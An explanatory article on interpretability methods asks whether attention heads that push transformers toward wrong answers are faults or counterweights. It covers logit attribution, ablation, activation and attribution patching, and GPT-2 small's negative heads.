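# Positive and negative component contributions in neural networks: does a net-negative attention head indicate a fault or a counterweight?

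## What does it mean for a component to push towards the wrong answer?

A component makes a negative contribution when its output lowers the model's score for the correct answer. This is easiest to define in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because a transformer computes its prediction by adding up vectors from many parts. Some of those parts are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Others are MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), feed-forward networks that work on each position separately and are made up of simple units called neurons. Because the vectors are added together, we can measure how much each part contributes to the correct answer's score, and for some parts the contribution is consistently negative.

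Researchers disagree about why a trained model contains such parts. The parts might be defects that training did not remove, or they might limit the effects of other parts. Weighing these explanations first requires knowing what the negative number measures.

### From a text to a probability

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Just before that it produces a list of raw scores, the logits, one per token. The softmax function turns the logits $\pi$ into probabilities:

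$$p_i = \frac{e^{\pi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\pi_j}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. For a correct token $y$ and a wrong token $w$, the ratio of probabilities is $p_y/p_w = e^{\pi_y-\pi_w}$, so the logit difference $\pi_y-\pi_w$ is the natural logarithm of this ratio. It is measured in nats, and a difference of 2 nats means the correct token is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

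Training adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the actual next token across a very large body of text. This procedure does not use the narrow tests on which researchers later find negative components.

One such test recurs throughout this literature. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and they measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, so much of the remainder must have gone to tokens that were neither name. The logit difference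 excludes those tokens, which is convenient for studying the choice between two names but a limitation for almost anything else.

### What a head reads and writes

At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the token and its position, and every layer then adds to it. If $a^l$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $l$ and $m^l$ the output of its MLP, the stream after the last layer $L$ is

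$$z = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^l + m^l\right)$$

with $x_0$ for the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that each $a^l$ splits further, into one independent term per head. They also drew out a consequence of the addition that matters a good deal for negative scores. What one component writes stays in the stream until another component deletes it, and the only way to delete something from a sum is to add its negative.

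A head does two separable things. Its query-key part decides where it reads: the head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including that one, takes the dot products, and passes them through a softmax to get attention weights that sum to 1. Its output-value part decides what it writes, by multiplying the vector at each position it reads from by a fixed matrix. The head's output at position $t$ is

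$$h_t = \sum_{s\le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

where $A_{t,s}$ is the attention weight, $x_s$ the stream that the head reads at position $s$, and $W_{OV}$ the output-value matrix. Two heads with the same attention pattern and opposite $W_{OV}$ would read the same word and write opposite vectors. GPT-2 small comes close to having such a pairing, since some of its late heads copy the names they attend to and two others write against them.

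### Splitting the score into signed terms

Direct logit attribution (DLA) carries the sum through to the output. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one column $u_i$ per vocabulary token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, wrote out the steps for a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. There the rescaling divides $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies by a learned diagonal matrix $G$. The logit of token $i$ is therefore

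$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\, z\, G\, u_i$$

Subtract the wrong token's logit from the correct token's, and write $z$ as the sum of all component outputs $v_k$, the embedding included:

$$\pi_y - \pi_w = \sum_k C_k, \qquad C_k = \frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\, v_k\, G\,(u_y - u_w)$$

The contribution of component $k$, written $C_k$, is positive when the component's vector points partly along the direction from the wrong token to the correct one, and negative when it points partly the opposite way.

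The one complication is $\sigma(z)$, which depends on the whole stream, so strictly the components do not act independently. The usual remedy is to hold $\sigma$ at the value it took when the model ran on that prompt, which makes the last step linear. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes this as a fixed-scale approximation. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant, but both operations fit into the same sum. The decomposition describes a completed run very accurately. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) added up the contributions of all heads and MLPs in their models and came within 0.05 nats of the actual logit. The decomposition is less reliable for predicting what the model would do without some component, because removing it would change $\sigma$ and the output of every later component that reads from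 the stream.

A component that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, but it would get a large score if the score used only the correct token's logit. Using a difference between logits cancels that constant, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes for its own version of the method. McGrath and colleagues used a single logit and removed the constant by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary.

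When the score is a difference between two logits, it depends on which wrong answer the researcher chose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has appeared twice. In the sentence about Mary and John, it leaves the "Mary" logit unchanged and lowers the "John" logit, so it contributes +1 to the logit difference even though it only suppresses names.

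Real models contain components of this kind. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a network that places digits on a grid of rows, columns and boxes. Certain heads lower the logits of digits already present in their part of the grid and raise those of absent digits, as the puzzle requires. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies DLA to a language model instructed not to use a particular word. Attention in layer 27 lowered the forbidden word's logit, which favors following the instruction, both when the model avoided the word and when it didn't. On prompts that strongly invited the word but where the model avoided it, the feed-forward network in that layer added 9.7 to the word's logit and attention contributed −1.2. Where the model produced the word, the figures were +12.4 and −0.8.

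So a minus sign means little until we name the token, or the pair of tokens, it refers to. For the same reason, we need to distinguish a negative head from a net-negative component. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines a negative head as an attention head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens. A net-negative component is one whose average contribution to the correct answer is below zero on a stated dataset and measure. The head in the Mary-and-John example above would be a negative head but not a net-negative component.

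### A right answer with one part against it

Suppose a model has three components that matter on some prompt, and they contribute +4.0, +1.5 and −2.0 to the logit difference between the correct token and the wrong one. The total is +3.5, which makes the correct token about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The model answers correctly even though the third component pushes towards the wrong answer.

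Removing the third component and leaving everything else unchanged raises the difference to 5.5 and the ratio to about 245. If the two tokens were the only candidates, the correct one's probability would rise from 97.1% to 99.6%. On this prompt, the component therefore lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer. Whether that is bad depends on how often the model is right in similar situations, which can't be determined from a single prompt.

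In larger models, each head contributes less and more heads contribute. Gao and Gao studied how three models of three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels ("foo", "bar") for sentences from a dozen examples in the prompt. They report that no single head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so it takes at least seven heads to contribute 1.3 nats to an answer. About two dozen heads, which they call brakes, push against the most recent label. Removing the brakes nearly triples the model's average margin for the correct label, but it also biases the model towards the most recent label.

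### Removing a component

DLA measures contributions without changing the run. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output, lets the rest of the model run, and records how the answer changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. They explained that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt.

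Activation patching is the more controlled relative of ablation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the internal activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one component's output from the clean run. Writing LD for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

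$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the component alone brought back the whole preference for "Paris", and 0 means it made no difference. A component that opposes the answer gives a value below 0, because restoring its normal output moves the model further from "Paris".

Patching can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run denoising. Noising tests whether the model needs the component to maintain its behaviour, while denoising tests whether the component is enough to restore it, and the two can give different results. Noising a negative component raises measured performance.

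An ablation usually captures a component's total effect, which includes both its own addition to the output and the resulting changes in later components. DLA captures only the direct effect, the part that reaches the logits straight through the residual stream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, can isolate parts of the total effect by changing a component's output only along chosen routes. The direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. A later head may cancel what an earlier one wrote, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) warns that the direct score can then point the wrong way.

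The sign convention for ablation follows from the toy example. A component's contribution is the intact score minus the score without it:

$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{intact}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{without } k}$$

A component's contribution is negative if removing it raises the correct answer's score. Removing the third component above raises the score from 3.5 to 5.5, so its contribution is 3.5 − 5.5 = −2.0. Wang and colleagues reason this way about GPT-2 small. Patching out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) lowers the logit difference, so those heads contribute positively, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 contribute negatively because patching them out raises it.

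Many papers subtract in the opposite order, ablated minus intact, including those by McGrath and colleagues and Wang (2026). Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* studies heads that oppose the correct answer in the Pythia family of language models. It reports a shift of +0.29 nats after removing one group of these heads, which is a contribution of −0.29 when calculated as intact minus ablated. The sign is easy to misread, and misreading it reverses the finding.

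### One prompt, an average, and a count of right answers

"The component hurts the model" can mean at least three things: that it lowered the correct answer's score on one prompt, that it does so on average over a dataset, or that the model gets more answers wrong (or has a higher loss) because of it. None of these implies the next. The toy example extends to four prompts, with the first two components merged into one column:

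| Prompt | All other components | Opposing component | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.5 | −2.0 | +3.5 |
| 2 | +5.5 | −2.0 | +3.5 |
| 3 | +5.5 | −2.0 | +3.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean | +3.875 | −1.125 | +2.75 |

The component is net-negative, with a mean contribution of −1.125, so removing it would raise the mean logit difference from 2.75 to 3.875. But the model currently answers all four prompts correctly, and without the component it would get the fourth one wrong and its average loss, counting only the two candidate tokens, would rise from 0.14 to 0.33 nats.

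Suppose the last row were different, with the other components giving +1.0 and the opposing component giving −2.0, as it does in every other row. The fourth answer would then be wrong because of the opposing component, and removing that component would improve every measure. A mean below zero is compatible with both the original table and this changed one.

This gap appears in Wang's experiments, where Pythia models had to infer a hidden rule from four labelled pairs of digits and apply it to a fifth. In one setting, removing both the heads that support the correct label and the heads that oppose it lowered the mean log-probability difference by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Wang explains that the mean depends on how far the difference shifts on each prompt, while accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Accuracy can therefore rise while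 the mean falls if small shifts correct close calls and large shifts lower the difference on other prompts without changing their answers.

### Six explanations for a negative score

The literature contains half a dozen explanations for why a component scores below zero. They are not mutually exclusive, and two or three of them could apply to the same head on different inputs.

A component that pushes towards the wrong answer may be a fault, meaning that it makes the model worse by a stated standard and brings no compensating benefit by that standard. Wang provides the strongest recent evidence for this. Zero-ablating the opposing heads, which the paper calls cancellers, raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. The standard matters, though, because one group of cancellers supported correct answers when Wang tested it on a task about antonyms.

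The counterweight reading is that the component opposes particular other components, and so improves predictions over a wider range of inputs than the test covers. McDougall and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict a repeat of "love", and head 10.7 lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war". The same head lowers the score of the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John.

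A calibration effect is similar, but the component doesn't have to respond to any particular error. Calibration is the agreement between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. Suppose the model in the toy example is right on 97% of prompts like the first. Then a probability of 97.1% is about correct and 99.6% is overconfident, so a component that subtracts 2.0 on every such prompt improves calibration. Wang and colleagues suggested something like this when they speculated that their two negative heads let the model "hedge" against a high loss on its mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later reported that head 10.7 does improve the model's overall calibration.

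The regulariser reading has the least support of the six explanations. A regulariser keeps a network from depending too heavily on a few features or parts. Dropout, for example, switches off activations at random during training. A head in a finished model is not a regulariser in that sense, so the claim has to be that opposing parts made the network sturdier while it learned. The closest idea in this literature is a conjecture by McGrath and colleagues about self-repair, the tendency of later components to partly compensate for an ablation. They suggest that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may occasionally break components, and that a network able to absorb such damage would train better. They present this as a guess, and it concerns redundancy more than negative signs.

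Under the clean-up explanation, a component removes information because the residual stream has limited room. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons read information that earlier components wrote and write its negative back to the stream, which clears space for later use. If that information pointed towards the correct token, the component that removes it gets a negative score, even if the model had already used the information. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers in their Chinchilla model that push down the likeliest token, and that push less when the attention layers promoting it are ablated. That pattern fits both clean-up and a counterweight, and the sign of the score does not distinguish them.

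Finally, a negative score may result from the way it is measured. Zhang and Nanda give the example of head 0.10 in GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names and, according to earlier evidence, helps with the Mary-and-John task. Patching gave the head a negative score when they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the repeated name's embedding, but not when they replaced the name with another. The noise had largely removed the head's normal attention pattern, and they suspect that it had broken the head's ordinary behaviour before the measurement began.

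## When does the sign depend on how the contribution is measured?

A component can write the same vector in two studies and get a positive score in one and a negative score in the other. The score also depends on which output the researchers read, what they replace the component with, which paths through the network they count, and whether they rerun the model or estimate the effect from a gradient.

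### Which output to read

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and A is correct. Without one head, their logits are 2, 2 and 0. The head adds −1, −3 and 0, which leaves 1, −1 and 0.

| Measure | Without the head | With the head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Logit of A minus the mean logit | 0.67 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 0 | 2 | +2 |
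| Logit of A minus logit of C | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of A | 0.47 | 0.67 | +0.20 |
| Loss when A is correct | 0.76 | 0.41 | −0.35 (an improvement) |

The head lowers the logit of A, the correct answer, so it counts as harmful by that measure. But it lowers the logit of B, A's only serious rival, three times as much, so A's probability rises. The sign also depends on which wrong answer A is compared with. The head adds 2 to the logit difference between A and B but subtracts 1 from the difference between A and C.

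The softmax formula explains the disagreement. If the head adds $\delta_j$ to the logit of token $j$, and $p_j$ is that token's probability without the head, the correct token's log-probability changes by

$$\Delta \log p_y = \delta_y - \log \sum_j p_j\, e^{\delta_j}$$

The head therefore helps the correct token when it adds more to that token than to its competitors on average, with likelier competitors weighted more heavily. The centred logit (the logit minus the mean over the vocabulary) makes a similar comparison but weights every token equally. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a head could subtract 1 from the correct token and 3 from 40,000 tokens that already had almost no probability. The head's centred score would be +1.4, but it would cut the correct token's probability from 0.50 to 0.27.

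The probabilities $p_j$ come from the rest of the model, so under a probability or loss measure the sign can vary between prompts even if the head's output doesn't. Suppose the logits for A, B and C start at 2, −2 and 2, which makes C the rival. The same additions of −1, −3 and 0 then lower A's probability from 0.50 to 0.27. The logit differences A − B and A − C still change by +2 and −1, as before.

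Log-probability at least doesn't require choosing a single wrong answer for comparison. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used it for its main experiments, noting that a contrast with one wrong token may mean little when a prompt has several plausible continuations. *Cooperative or Competitive?* (Qu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which compare the correct answer with all the alternatives together. In the first three-token example, the head raises A's log-odds by 0.81.

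Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they describe how it can mislead. In a denoising experiment, the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that merely damages the model pushes its output towards uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and raises the logit difference. They recommend checking the two logits separately. When a researcher instead ablates part of a run that was giving the right answer, general damage tends to lower the logit difference, which makes the ablated component look useful. A negative score from that kind of ablation is therefore hard to explain as general damage alone.

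### How probability can miss a negative head

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of measure affects which heads a patching experiment finds. They corrupted 500 sentences of the Mary-and-John type by changing the second "John" in each to "Mary", then restored one head's output at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They detected both of GPT-2 small's known negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, when they measured the effect by logit difference, but missed 11.10 when they measured it by probability.

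The miss happened because the probability had little room to fall. In the corrupted run, the original correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Effects averaged 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the detection threshold at −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so its effect was negative but too small to be detected.

Probability can miss an opposing component if the corrupted prompt leaves the right answer's probability too low to fall much further. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the repeated name, the right name had a probability of 0.13, and they could detect both heads using probability. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability was only 0.0005, and they could detect the heads using the logit difference but not probability. For this reason, they recommend the logit difference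 and advise against probability. Ablating a component in a normal run has the reverse problem, because the right answer's probability may have little room to rise. If it is already 97%, removing an opposing component can add at most three percentage points.

They also consider KL divergence a reasonable choice. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it detected both heads in these experiments. It is less suitable for establishing a head's sign by ablation, because the divergence is zero for the intact model and any change to the output can only increase it. Removing a helpful head and removing an opposing one therefore both give positive numbers. Heimersheim and Nanda later advised computing several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

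### What to put in the component's place

An ablation compares a component's output with a substitute, and the choice of substitute can change the sign of the measured contribution. For example, a head might contribute −1.0 to the logit difference on one prompt, −3.0 on average over the dataset and +0.5 on another prompt. If we count only the head's direct effect and hold the final scale fixed, zero ablation gives a contribution of −1.0 on the first prompt. Mean ablation gives −1.0 − (−3.0) = +2.0, because the head opposes the answer less on this prompt than it does on average. Resampling from the other prompt gives −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5.

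Averaging over a dataset doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. Write $v(x)$ for the head's output on prompt $x$, $d(x)$ for the direction from the wrong answer to the correct one, and bars for averages over the dataset. The average direct contribution under mean ablation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-\bar v)\cdot d\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[v\cdot d\big] - \bar v\cdot \bar d$$

The first term on the right is the average under zero ablation. The two baselines agree when $\bar d$ is zero, which happens when each name is the right answer as often as the wrong one. But suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a head always writes 1 nat towards "no". Zero ablation gives this head an average of −0.6, while mean ablation gives it 0. DLA involves no ablation, but it also gives −0.6 because it counts the head's entire output.

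Researchers don't agree on what should replace a component's output when measuring its contribution. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that some studies add Gaussian noise to the output while others set it to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to take the replacement from a corrupted prompt, because this usually keeps the model closer to its normal operating conditions and lets the researcher change one feature of the prompt at a time. However, the experiment then detects only components that respond to that feature. They give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that lowers the score of every country name would write much the same vector in both runs, so patching it would have little effect, whereas zero ablation could show that it lowers the probability of "Germany".

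Noise can also make a baseline misleading by disturbing the components that a measurement depends on. Zhang and Nanda suspected this when patching gave the apparently helpful head 0.10 a negative score, and they found further signs of it in GPT-2 small's name movers, the late heads that copy the right name. On clean prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise in the prompt, they placed 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a name swap but only about half of it after noise. This evidence is tentative, but it is a reason to repeat any surprising negative result with ordinary text as the corrupted prompt.

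### Direct and total effects

Suppose a head directly lowers the correct answer's score by 2.0 but also passes on information that lets a later head raise that score by 3.0. Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures only the first head's direct effect, −2.0, while ablation measures its total effect, +1.0. Calling the head "net-negative" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which effect is meant.

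Kramár and colleagues provide some evidence of how strongly direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect, on prompts that asked for a city's country. A ratio above 1 means that the indirect effect works against the direct one. Among neurons with a direct effect, the median was 0.77, but two neurons that a gradient method had badly underrated had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. Because the ratio ignores signs, a value of 5.35 means that the opposing indirect effect is either 81% as large as the direct effect, if the total effect has the same sign as the direct one, or 119% as large, if the signs differ.

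A component that acts at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, so its direct logit attribution (DLA) is zero even if the correct answer depends on it or removing it would improve the answer.

Path patching can show which paths produced a component's total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two cases. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads what A wrote and amplifies or cancels it. Patching whole components can give the same result in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second. A claim that B is a counterweight to A needs this kind of evidence. Self-repair complicates the evidence, because ablating A may also change what later components write.

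### The final rescaling

DLA holds fixed the scale by which the model finally divides the residual stream, but removing a component changes that scale and with it every other component's contribution. Let $D$ be the intact logit difference, $C$ the component's DLA score, and $\rho$ the scale without the component divided by the scale with it. The direct effect when the scale can change is

$$E = D - \frac{D-C}{\rho} = \frac{C-(1-\rho)D}{\rho}$$

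With $D = 4$, a component that scores +0.1 under DLA and whose removal makes the scale 5% smaller ($\rho = 0.95$) has a direct effect of −0.11. The component writes slightly in favour of the correct answer, but it also enlarges the stream, and the rescaling shrinks the other components' support for that answer by more than 0.1. The reverse can happen to a component that cancels part of the stream. If it scores −0.1 and its removal makes the scale 5% larger, its direct effect is +0.10. When the total logit difference is positive, the two measures disagree in sign only if $C$ lies between 0 and $(1-\rho)D$, which is between 0 and 0.2 in the first case, so small scores are much more likely to be affected than large ones.

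In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared DLA with the measured direct effect of each attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They tested GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm, its normalisation step, which they removed by replacing its variable scale with a constant, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model. In the original GPT-2 small, the average gap between DLA and the measured effect was 49% of the average size of the measured effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the model fine-tuned with LayerNorm left in place, the gap was 58%. Without LayerNorm it was zero, as follows from the algebra.

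That is a large error in size, but it doesn't show how many heads changed sign. Baroni and colleagues also scored the raw logit of the correct token, which contains an arbitrary offset. Most studies of negative heads use logit differences, which remove that offset. Because the error in the formula grows with $D$, the 49% figure may not apply to those studies.

The earlier paper *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined how GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year. It compared the projection of neuron outputs onto the logits, which is the same idea as DLA, with direct effects measured by path patching. For the three most important neurons in one MLP layer, and for groups of neurons, the two measures differed in magnitude but not in sign. This is expected from the formula, because components picked for their large contributions are the least likely to change sign.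 A head with a small score, such as a DLA score of −0.05 in a model with a logit difference of 4, should be checked with the scale recomputed.

Confidence neurons act almost entirely through the LayerNorm scale. They write large vectors that affect all logits about equally, so they contribute almost nothing to the difference between any two tokens' logits. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the original model's loss but didn't change the loss of the version without LayerNorm.

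### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Exact patching requires a new run for each component, which becomes impractical at scale. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. The method that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, put forward estimates all of the effects at once. If $a$ is a component's output, $a'$ its replacement and $M$ the measure of interest, the estimated effect of the replacement is

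$$\hat I = (a'-a)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

This needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the number of components. It assumes that $M$ keeps changing at the same rate as in the intact run, which fails in attention. When a single key changes, a head's attention weight on it is an S-shaped function of its score, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch to an earlier component lowers a head's attention score for the right name from 6 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02.

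In this example, the gradient estimate for the attention change alone has the right sign but the wrong size. The sign can also be wrong when the patch has a second effect. Suppose a full unit of attention adds 1 nat to the correct answer's score, and the same patch also raises that score directly by 0.30. The true effect of the patch is −0.88 + 0.30 = −0.58, so the original component was helping. The gradient estimate is −0.02 + 0.30 = +0.28, which makes the component look net-negative.

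Even without a flat region, a small estimation error can flip the sign of a total when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. If a patch changes the score by +2.0 along one route and −1.9 along another, the true total is +0.1. Overestimating the size of the negative effect by 5% shrinks the estimated total to about 0.005, and overestimating it by 10% gives −0.09. The same problem can arise when summing estimates over token positions. Across prompts, real effects can cancel even with no estimation error. A component that contributes +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half has an average contribution of zero.

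Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, handles saturation and cancellation separately. For saturated attention, it recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For cancelling routes, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. On Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, AtP\* found important components that the basic method had ranked far too low. Blocking layers helped less over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

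Taking absolute values is a sensible way to find components that matter, but it discards the sign. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each prompt pair before averaging, so that opposite effects don't cancel. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that in edge attribution patching, a variant that scores the connections between components, a unit's score is the sum of the absolute scores of its connections. A high absolute score doesn't show whether a head is net-negative. Kramár and colleagues also didn't test how closely the sizes of their estimates matched those of the true effects, because they intended the estimates as a filter before exact patching.

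Later methods mostly try to improve the estimate. *Beyond Patching* describes a version that uses integrated gradients, averaging the slope along the path from the clean state to the corrupted one. In the attention example, averaging the slope at four evenly spaced points gives −0.89, close to the true −0.88. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also takes the curvature of the measure into account. Curvature at a single point can't fully correct for strong saturation, because the slope and the curvature are both almost zero there. In the attention example, adding a second-order term at the starting point would only move the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10.

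*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether a few exact patches can reveal errors that carry over to other estimates, on the same prompt or on different ones, and whether the gain in accuracy justifies the extra computation. It also lists other recent remedies, including relevance patching, which replaces gradients with a different set of propagation coefficients, and a method that changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation.

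Baroni and colleagues compared exact and estimated patching on 480 Mary-and-John prompts and found that removing LayerNorm, which had seemed a likely source of much of the error, didn't improve the estimates. They concluded that other nonlinearities probably cause the errors. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, first tried edge attribution patching and similar shortcuts. The resulting circuits didn't reproduce enough of the model's behaviour, so the study switched to a circuit search for attention heads that takes more compute. Anyone who wants to establish the sign of a few heads can use exact patching instead of an estimate, because it only takes a lot of compute when there are many candidates.

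### Which other components are present

Ablating one component measures its contribution when everything else is intact. Its contribution could have a different sign if some of the other components were missing. Cooperative game theory has tools for this problem, which treat components as players and assign a score $v(S)$ to the model when only the set $S$ is active. The Shapley value of a component is its average contribution over all orders in which the components could join. The Harsanyi dividend of a set measures what its members produce together beyond what all the smaller sets within it account for:

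$$w(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For two heads, P and Q, this is $v(PQ) - v(P) - v(Q) + v(\varnothing)$. The table gives its value for two invented pairs, where the score with neither head is zero.

| | Two heads that copy the same name | A head and a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Score with P alone | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Score with Q alone | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Score with both | 3.5 | 2.5 |
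| Harsanyi dividend of the pair | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Contribution of Q when P is present | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley value of Q | +1.75 | −0.25 |

Both pairs have the same negative dividend. In the copying pair, neither head opposes the answer, and the dividend is negative only because the two heads' effects largely overlap. In the counterweight pair, Q helps alone, hurts when P is present, and has a slightly negative Shapley value. A negative dividend is a property of the combination, so it can't identify Q or P as the harmful part.

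Qu and colleagues computed these dividends within each attention layer of language models such as Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped the heads in each layer into eight players and masked a group by making its attention nearly uniform, so its heads still output an average over the positions they can attend to. A few combinations had large positive dividends, most were close to zero, and some were negative. They interpret the negative dividends as implicit competition, but the copying pair shows that redundancy would also produce them.

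Qu and colleagues also developed a procedure that keeps the group with the largest dividend and evens out excessive attention in the remaining heads. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight text classification datasets from 66.5% to 77.0%. This doesn't show that combinations with negative dividends had been holding the model back, because the procedure adjusted heads outside the best group whether or not they belonged to such combinations. The sum of all the dividends also rose, which Qu and colleagues take as a sign of more cooperation. But by the definition above, that sum always equals the score of the complete set, so an increase only confirms that the model became more confident in the right answers.

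The sign also depends on how the subsets are weighted. Kramár and colleagues tested a method that patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of sets that include a given component with that of sets that don't. If each component has a probability $q$ of being patched, Q's average contribution in the counterweight pair is $-1.5(1-q) + 1.0q$, which is negative below $q = 0.6$ and positive above it. When the random sets are small, the method gives results close to those of ordinary single ablation. Kramár and colleagues show that, under a simple model of interactions, its bias is proportional to the patching probability.

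Sampling is unnecessary for a small set of heads, because every combination can be tested. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected sets of five heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ablated all 31 possible combinations in each set. Single-head and group effects differed substantially. One head dominated the arithmetic set in Qwen2.5-7B, while the set for questions about digits in Llama-3-8B depended on all five heads together. But Quirke chose the heads because removing them hurt performance on the task, so these sets can't show how often a head that opposes the answer would change sign depending on which other heads are ablated.

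## What do the negative heads in GPT-2 small do?

The best-understood components with a negative score are two attention heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10. Researchers discovered both using the Mary-and-John sentences, where the heads lower the score of the right name. Later work on ordinary web text found that head 10.7 mostly lowers the score of words that earlier parts of the model predict and that already appear in the text. The right name in the Mary-and-John sentences is such a word.

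### How the heads turned up

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They used path patching to find the heads that carry out this rule, working backwards from the output.

They paired each sentence with a second one that had the same structure but three unrelated names, and so had no single right answer. They ran the model on both sentences and stored every head's output. Then they reran the first sentence with one head's output taken from the second, keeping the other heads at their original outputs and letting the MLP layers recompute. The change could therefore reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP layers, not through other heads.

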